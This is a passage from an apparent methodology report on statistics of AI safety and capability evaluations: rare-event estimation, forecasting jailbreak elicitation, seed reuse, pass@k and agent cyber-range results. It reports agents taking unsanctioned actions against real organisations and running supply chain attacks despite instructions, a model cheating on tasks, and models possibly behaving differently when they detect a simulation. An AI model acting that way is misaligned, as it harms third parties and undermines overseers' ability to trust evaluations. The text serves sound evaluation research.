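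Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the altered model. They adjust its parameters to make the event more likely, and limit the adjustment when a few answers start to carry most of the weight in the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, with probabilities between 10^(−7) and 10^(−9), it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. For events below 10^(−7) in GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 draws were, on average, within 1.2 powers of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from three in a million.

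The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. This makes the test convincing for the cases it covers, but the models are small, and a harmful plan is much harder to define than these events. Training also needs a smooth score that rises as an answer gets closer to the event.

Other methods move towards a rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million could be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten of the samples that reached the stage before. The paper studies rare inputs that trigger an undesirable output, and reports that an earlier method tends to overestimate their probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples chains of gradually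 modified texts, using a score to guide the changes. Yang and colleagues found that this approach never reached any of their events with true probabilities below about 10^(−5), perhaps because small changes to a text rarely lead to a completely different kind of answer.

Independent draws matter for these methods too. An importance-sampling run that reuses one seed contains only one weighted answer. Deleting similar answers would invalidate the average, because the formula must include every draw, even the harmless ones.

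### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Even exact rates for a few hundred prompts do not tell an evaluator what will happen when users send millions of others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the riskiest prompts in a small evaluation. For each prompt, they measure its elicitation probability p, which is the same as our behaviour rate b(i), and convert it to a score:

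score = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest prompt in a larger set. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and the line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers argue informally that this pattern should apply to language models, but they don't prove it.

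Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of −log₁₀ p then falls from 3 to 2. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies this value by two thirds. The forecast elicitation probability for the riskiest prompt is therefore about 5% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

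Jones and colleagues tested the method with up to 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because they could read that directly from the model without sampling. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for at least 10,000. The baseline assumes that the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution. An error of 1 in the table means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

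| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger evaluations gave better forecasts. With 900 prompts and a target of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error in a safety evaluation, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

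In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. The researchers excluded substances for which one of the first 100 prompts already exceeded 50%. This test is closer to a normal safety evaluation, although an answer can contain a keyword without being useful.

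In every experiment, the researchers extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000 and assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption would fail if users shared successful jailbreaks. The researchers also acknowledge that a line fitted through ten points depends a lot on which prompts are in the evaluation.

Angell and colleagues later tested this kind of forecast with sampled answers instead of fixed sentences. They had Grok-3 reword 309 StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, evaluated a random 30% of the rewordings and used the results to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but with 25 rewordings per request, virtually every request in the second group also had some rewordings in the first. The test therefore shows that forecasts hold for new wordings of known requests. Testing whether they also hold for new requests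 would require a split by request.

Wording alone has a large effect. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The lowest probabilities are too small to check by sampling answers, but sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers more often.

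### How deduplication and filters could distort a forecast

Jones and colleagues did not test how deduplication or filtering affects their forecasts, so the effects described here are inferences from how the method works. The method uses only the ten riskiest prompts, so deleting a few of them could change the forecasts more than deleting half of the rest.

In a set of 10,000 prompts that fits the example above, 100 prompts are at or above 0.1%, and ten of those are at or above 1%. If the riskiest prompts resemble one another because they use the same trick, deduplication might reduce these counts to 50 and two. The set would shrink by only half a percent, but a line through the two new points would give 9% for the riskiest of a million prompts instead of 26%.

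Which forecast is better, 9% or 26%, again depends on whether the similar prompts reflect real use or come from a prompt generator that kept repeating itself. Deleting duplicates that are unrelated to risk is less of a problem, since it leaves the distribution unchanged and only makes the forecast noisier.

Filtering outputs changes the elicitation probabilities. If a length limit removes half of the harmful answers and few others, it roughly halves every small probability. In the example, this lowers the forecast for a million prompts from 26% to 17%. Deleting duplicate outputs tends to have the opposite effect. It inflates the rate for prompts that draw repetitive refusals, and those prompts could fill the top ten.

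If reused seeds make all the draws for a prompt identical, its measured probability is either 0 or 1, and the score is infinite in both cases. If the sample is ten different draws repeated many times, the lowest measurable probability above zero is 10%, so most of the prompts that should define the tail will appear to have no risk.

Jones and colleagues delete any generated prompt that already contains the answer's keyword. They want to simulate an attacker who doesn't know the answer, so the filter makes sense for their purpose. But real users may well include the keyword, and prompts that contain it are probably more likely to elicit it, so a forecast for all users would have to include those prompts.

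### What repeated agent runs add

Repeated runs cost much more when the model acts as an agent over many steps, so evaluators often have only a few dozen. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives results for 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. In ten runs, or 8.2%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, but the rate should be calculated per run because one run can contain several actions.

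The overall rate does not show the large difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. We calculated the intervals below ourselves, assuming independent runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
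| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |

At these rates, an evaluator who ran each model once would have a 77% chance of seeing no unsafe behaviour. The other five models showed none, but this is weak evidence. If their 44 runs were divided evenly, each model had about nine, which gives an upper bound of about 28% on its rate of unsafe behaviour.

The runs were not fully independent. UK AISI reports that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and that later agents found and reused material left by an earlier one. The true intervals are therefore wider than those calculated by assuming independence. If the average correlation between the 43 runs of Mythos 5 were only 0.05, their effective sample size would be about 14. Separate sampling seeds don't prevent this correlation, because agents can still reuse what earlier ones left in the environment. AISI also says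 it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a later, simulated evaluation in which AISI recorded a complete unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5. The chance of seeing no attack in ten independent runs is 3% at the 29.2% rate and 52% at the 6.3% rate. An evaluation with ten runs per model could therefore easily have recorded no attacks for both older models.

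Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. If it was the same for each model, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks for GPT-6 Astra and three for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 48 runs, the upper bound on GPT-5.5's attack rate would be about 6%, so its zero attacks would be little evidence that its rate differs from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would be much clearer, with intervals of 18% to 43% and 2% to 17% respectively.

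These rates come from one scenario with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and AISI warns that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true because they are averages over different situations.

Evaluators can save money by deciding as they go how many runs each task needs. UK AISI's optstop tool keeps running tasks where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Reused draws could make any such rule stop too early, because identical copies make an estimate look stable immediately. The stopping rule can also bias the estimate. If an evaluator samples the example prompt until the first compliant answer and reports one divided by the number of draws, the estimate averages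 8%, although the true rate is 2%.

### When greedy results are the right estimate

If a deployed system uses greedy decoding, a greedy evaluation measures the behaviour its users get. One answer per prompt is nearly enough, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would estimate the wrong quantity. A classifier that runs inside another program is a typical case. The 2% of sampled answers that comply with the example prompt would never reach users, because the model always refuses it under greedy decoding.

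The main reason to repeat a greedy run is that rounding errors can change its output. They probably caused most of the changes in wording between greedy runs in Larsen's study. A few repeats on the hardware and batch sizes used in deployment can show whether these errors also turn a refusal into compliance.

A greedy system's rare failures come from rare prompts, so the evaluator should test more prompts instead of repeating the same ones. The zero-event bound still applies, with prompts in place of draws. If 1,000 prompts sampled at random from real use all get safe greedy answers, the share of prompts with an unsafe answer is below about 0.3%. This bound does not hold for a hand-written test set. Rewording had a large effect in Angell and colleagues' experiment, which is also a reason to include several versions of each request.

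Greedy decoding can overstate or understate the risk from a system that samples its answers. It misses the example prompt's 2% compliance, but if the model complies with a prompt 55% of the time and always starts those answers with the same token, greedy decoding gives a rate of 100%. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0% of answers, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

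Developers who let customers choose the temperature have no single deployment setting to copy in evaluation. They would need to test the settings customers use most and the highest temperature available, because someone looking for a harmful answer can pick any setting and try as often as the system permits.

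## Effects on estimates of capability

Copied samples do not bias a model's average score, but they can badly understate how often it succeeds within several attempts. Capability evaluations report both measures. Some also choose a final answer by a vote among the model's answers, and copying has a different effect on that result.

### Average accuracy and the best of several attempts

Mean accuracy over independent runs estimates pass@1, the chance that one draw solves a task, as Yuan and colleagues note. The best of several attempts is a different quantity. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent draws solves it is

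pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task that the model solves 10% of the time therefore has a pass@10 of 65%.

The evaluator doesn't know p, and putting the observed share of successes in its place gives too low a result. With ten draws on this task, the estimate averages 49% instead of 65%. The curve flattens as p rises, so a lucky run raises the estimate by less than an unlucky run lowers it. The standard estimator avoids this bias. It takes n draws, at least as many as k, and counts the c successes among them:

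estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n draws, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is the chance that k draws picked at random from the record include no success. With 20 draws, two successes and k = 10, that chance is 24%, so the estimate is 76%. The estimator is right on average because any k of n independent draws are also k independent draws.

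This reasoning fails if all the draws are copies. On the task with a 10% success rate, ten copies all succeed in 10% of runs and all fail in the rest, so the estimate is either 100% or 0% in any one run and averages 10% across runs.

| Quantity, for a task solved 10% of the time | Average estimate, ten independent draws | Average estimate, ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | 10% | 10% |
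| pass@2 | 19% | 10% |
| pass@5 | 41% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 65% | 10% |
| Standard error of the accuracy | 9.5 points | 30 points |

Adding more tasks does not remove the bias in pass@10. With 100 such tasks, each with ten copied draws and its own seed, the measured pass@10 will be close to 10% and look precise. Average accuracy is still unbiased, but an evaluator who treats the 1,000 records as independent will report a standard error of 0.9 points when the real one is 3. Calculating the standard error from the 100 task averages gives the correct value even when the draws are copies.

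Partial copying causes a smaller bias. If the record contains ten copies each of ten independent draws, the pass@10 estimate averages about 50%. An evaluator with a log of the seeds can drop the extra copies and set n to 10, which brings the average back to 65%. Dropping records because their text matches, however, distorts a success rate just as it distorts a behaviour rate.

Some evaluators also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A task solved 90% of the time has a pass^10 of 35%, but ten copies of one sample give an average estimate of 90%. Copying therefore makes a model look more reliable than it is, as well as less capable at its best. A pass@k that does not rise with k is a warning sign, because it means every task has either all successes or all failures. The model could really behave this way, but copies produce the same pattern. Sampling again with separate seeds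 will distinguish the two.

### Voting among copies

Majority voting, or self-consistency, draws several solutions and returns the most common answer. If the solutions are copies of one draw, voting has no effect, good or bad. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%, the majority of nine independent draws is right 73% of the time, but the majority of nine copies is right only 60% of the time. On a harder question, where the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the independent majority is right 27% of the time and the copied one 40%.

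Cached copies can decide a majority vote even if they are only some of the answers. If a cache supplies five of the nine answers from one stored draw, that draw wins whatever the other four are, so a vote that appears to combine nine separate answers depends on only one.

Duplicate draws could reverse a conclusion about whether voting is worth the extra compute. In Mirzaei's experiment, a vote among eight draws raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by almost 14 points. If the eight draws were copies of one another, the average gain would be zero and voting would appear useless.

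Mirzaei also uses a single pool of 16 solutions per question to calculate how accuracy grows with the number of votes. For each number of votes, the script picks that many solutions from the pool at random, takes the majority and repeats this 200 times. As with pass@k, the method works because any subset of independent draws is also independent, but if the solutions were copies of one another, accuracy would stay the same for any number of votes.

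### Agreement that looks like certainty

Some systems measure confidence by the share of draws that give the same answer, and accept an answer if all the draws agree. This can work well when the draws are independent. Suppose a model answers a set of four-option questions. On half of them it is right 95% of the time, and on the other half it guesses at random.

| Five draws per question | Questions on which all five agree | Accuracy on those questions |
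|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | 99.6% |
| Copies | 100% | 60% |

When five answers are drawn independently, guesses rarely all agree, so agreement identifies the questions the model can answer. If the five answers are copies of one draw, they always agree, and the confidence score is 100% on every question even though the model gets two in five wrong. A system that sends only disputed answers to a person for checking would therefore leave all the wrong answers unchecked.

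Asking the model whether it is right may be no better. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model retries if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct on both benchmarks, so it never retried, although its ordinary answers were right on less than half of the competition questions. Independent draws can also agree on a wrong answer if the model reliably makes the same mistake, so agreement measures consistency and has to be compared with accuracy.

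### Sixteen repeats under one seed

In *Evaluation is All You Need* (June 2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested how repeating a seed affects benchmark scores. They ran four DeepSeek reasoning models on AIME24 and AIME25, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult science questions. They first ran each test 64 times without setting a seed. They then chose 16 seeds at random and had the models answer every question 16 times with each seed.

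| Model size (parameters) | AIME24 average, 64 unseeded runs | Range of those single runs | Range of 16-run averages, one seed each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 20.0% to 43.3% | 18.3% to 36.7% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 36.7% to 70.0% | 41.7% to 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 69.2% | 56.7% to 80.0% | 58.1% to 76.2% |
| 32 billion | 71.8% | 60.0% to 83.3% | 66.7% to 75.0% |

For the three smaller models, the ranges in the last column are not much narrower than those in the column before it, although averaging 16 independent runs should cut the standard deviation to a quarter. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion one under two of the 16 seeds, despite being 15 points behind on average. Scores varied less on GPQA Diamond, which has more questions. The 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 51.0% to 58.6% on that benchmark, and the largest model from 65.0% to 68.9%.

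We estimate from the published scores that, for the smallest model, 16 repeats with one seed gave about as much information as 1.5 independent runs. Single AIME24 runs of this model have a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, so averages of 16 independent runs should have one of about 1.5 points. The averages of 16 repeats with one seed have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The equivalent number of independent runs is 1.2 to 1.3 for the two middle models and about 5 for the largest, whose outputs probably diverged more because of rounding errors. These estimates are rough because each is based on only 16 seeds.

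Every AIME24 average for the two smaller models is a whole or half number of correct answers out of 30. Averages of 16 independent runs would usually include smaller fractions, such as 9 3/16. The scores look as if each seed gave only one or two different results per model.

### Why a settled score can be wrong

Zhu and colleagues chose 16 repeats because over 70% of their scores had stopped changing by the eighth. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 37 of 48 scores (16 seeds on three benchmarks) were final after the first repeat, and the other 11 were final after the second.

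The average score over independent runs settles near the model's true accuracy because lucky and unlucky results cancel. The average over copies of one run is also stable, but only because every copy repeats the first score, which may be far from the true accuracy. If s is the standard deviation of a single run, the standard error after N runs is s/√N for independent runs but remains s for copies. Only a comparison between seeds can reveal this error. On AIME24, an evaluator who used only seed 726 would have reported 18.3% for the smallest model, while one who used only seed 23242 would have reported 36.7%, and either score would have looked stable across repeated runs.

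Repeats can differ slightly without being independent. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 44 of 48 scores were still changing up to the sixteenth repeat, yet on AIME24 those repeats gave little more information than one run.

The study's baseline may have a related problem. To measure ordinary variation, Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole 64-run evaluation without setting a seed, expecting vLLM to use a new random seed for every inference. But 18 of 20 models on AIME24 and 15 of 20 on AIME25 got the same score in both evaluations, to one decimal place. Two independent averages of 64 runs should typically differ by about a point, and should match this closely less than one time in ten. The second evaluation therefore probably reused the random numbers of the first, as happens when an engine restarts from a fixed default seed.

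In their other experiments, splitting the three smaller models' calculations over two GPUs instead of one, or moving the instruction to the other side of the question, changed scores by at most 2 points. Many of these changes exceeded the baseline, but chance alone could have produced them. Using a different version of the AIME files changed scores by up to 3.9 points, which is too much for chance alone to explain. The difference between seeds is also too large to be chance alone, and it does not depend on the baseline.

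Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for how many independent runs a test needs:

N ≥ (z × s / e)²

Here e is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. For a margin of 1 point, the tested models need 69 to 116 runs on the AIME sets and 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond. These counts account only for the noise from sampling answers to those particular questions. The runs must also use different seeds, because the measured s can be close to zero when they share one.

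### Seed variance in newer benchmarks

Later studies report very different amounts of variation between runs, partly because they vary different things. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, used 20 seeds to generate its test questions, not to sample the model's tokens. Scores were highly consistent across these seeds, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949. This statistic compares the variation between seeds with the variation between models and conditions, so it can be high simply because the models differ a lot.

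*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds on every task measured. The model used greedy decoding, so changing the seed had almost no effect on its output. The paper acknowledges this and advises against using the spread as a confidence interval, because the spread leaves out the largest source of error, the choice of test items.

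Variation between runs matters less when the difference being measured is large. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compares two modes of running agents on 200 tasks, using five independent passes at a temperature of 0.5. Scores had standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. One trained model scored 17.7 points higher in the first mode, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so a single pass would almost certainly have shown the advantage. For the untrained model, the difference was 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a single pass could easily have given the wrong sign.

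### When an agent tries the same task again

Agents that write software or operate programs take many steps, and an early difference affects everything after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) used three models and two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) to collect 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that automated tests score. The measured pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

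Even at temperature zero, agents' scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, so a single run is not exact for agents either.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that gains of 2 to 3 points are common in comparisons of agent systems and fit within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. If two agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and one is truly 2 points better, the better agent will score lower in about 17% of single-run comparisons. By the usual formula, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about nine runs of each agent. Giving both agents the same random numbers, as described earlier for comparing models, would help little once their attempts diverge.

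Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs than the average over a benchmark. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work in business software. On a task about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Qwen's best score equalled Anthropic's Opus's, so a table of best results would rank the two together even though Qwen did not repeat that score. The variation was largest on complex tasks involving several applications, because attempts can diverge at more points.

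### Ten attempts at a network attack

Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have to judge a capability from about ten attempts. UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

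We calculated the intervals below on the assumption that the attempts are independent.

| Completed attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April version) | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 (May version) | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The observed rate doubled, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. AISI's conclusion that the newer version is stronger has other support. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version could not complete it.

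OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a similar case. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May figure is 3 of 10. The intervals are 6% to 51% and 11% to 60%, so neither result is enough to rank GPT-5.5 against the April version of Mythos Preview.

Counting completed steps uses more of the information in each attempt, since it shows progress even when a model never finishes. The April version averaged 22 of 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's charts shade the range between the lowest and highest run at each token budget. This band tends to be wider when there are more runs. A further independent run falls outside the range of ten earlier ones about 18% of the time, and outside the range of five about 33%. Some of the older models had only five runs at the largest budget, so the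 widths of their bands can't be compared with Mythos Preview's.

More recent results are clearer because two models succeeded in every run that reached an end. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) covered a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that reached an end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

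The bound for zero events also applies to zero failures. With 95% confidence, the success rate is above 78% for 12 successes in 12 runs and above 76% for 11 in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, so dropping it is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would lower the bound from 76% to 66%. A network configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and changing the number of runs or their seeds cannot correct for that.

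### One attempt, the mean or the best of many

A capability limit could refer to what a model does in one attempt, on average, or at its best. These measures can give very different results. For example, hypothetical model A has a 30% chance of solving each of ten tasks, while model B always solves three of them and never solves the other seven.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 30% | 30% |
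| pass@10 | 97% | 30% |
| pass^10 | almost 0% | 30% |

If the evaluator records ten copies of one draw for each task, model A's record will show about three tasks with ten successes and seven with none, just like model B's. Average accuracy will not reveal the error, but anyone who concludes that model A cannot do seven of the tasks will be wrong.

There are practical reasons to judge a model by one attempt per task. With a fixed budget, trying many tasks once estimates average performance across a broad field more precisely than trying a few tasks many times. One attempt also fits situations where failure is final. An attacker whose first attempt triggers an alarm may not get a second, though AISI's April evaluation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. But estimating the chance of success in one attempt at a particular task takes more than one run.

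The mean is the natural choice for comparing models and following trends. It describes what users can expect from ordinary use, stays unbiased when draws are correlated, and does not depend on an arbitrary k. But it can make a dangerous capability seem unlikely to appear. At a 2% success rate, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

For that reason, the best of many attempts is often the right measure of misuse risk. An attacker needs only one success and can usually recognise it. Based on 3 completions in 10, the pass@k estimator gives a 53% chance of at least one success in two attempts and a 92% chance in five. If the true rate is at the lower end of its interval, the chance in five attempts is only 44%, so an evaluator should report that uncertainty as well. The risk also depends on the cost of retrying. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according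 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten attempts would therefore cost less than $2,000, which would be unlikely to deter a serious attacker.

Best-of-many scores need a reliable way to recognise success. Someone with ten proposed proofs, one of them correct, cannot use the correct one without a way to check them. On a four-option test, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%, so the measure is meaningless. Scoring errors also accumulate over many attempts, as they do in a search for rare harmful answers. Scores also depend on the rules for what counts as success, as METR found with runs in which a model cheated.

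A model's best result over many attempts can still understate its capability. AISI usually caps each task in its shorter cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. More attempts under the cap would have given a better estimate of the capped success rate, but only a larger budget could show what the model could do without the cap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* likewise reports AISI's warning that the Zero Energy results show minimum capabilities.

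A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold should therefore set k to the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make, and report pass@k alongside the mean. The estimator needs at least k draws, so an evaluator with only ten cannot use it for an attacker who could make 50 attempts. If every attempt is at the same task, the evaluator can extrapolate from the success rate, but the range of estimates may be very wide. With no successes in ten independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%, and at that rate at least one of 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed.
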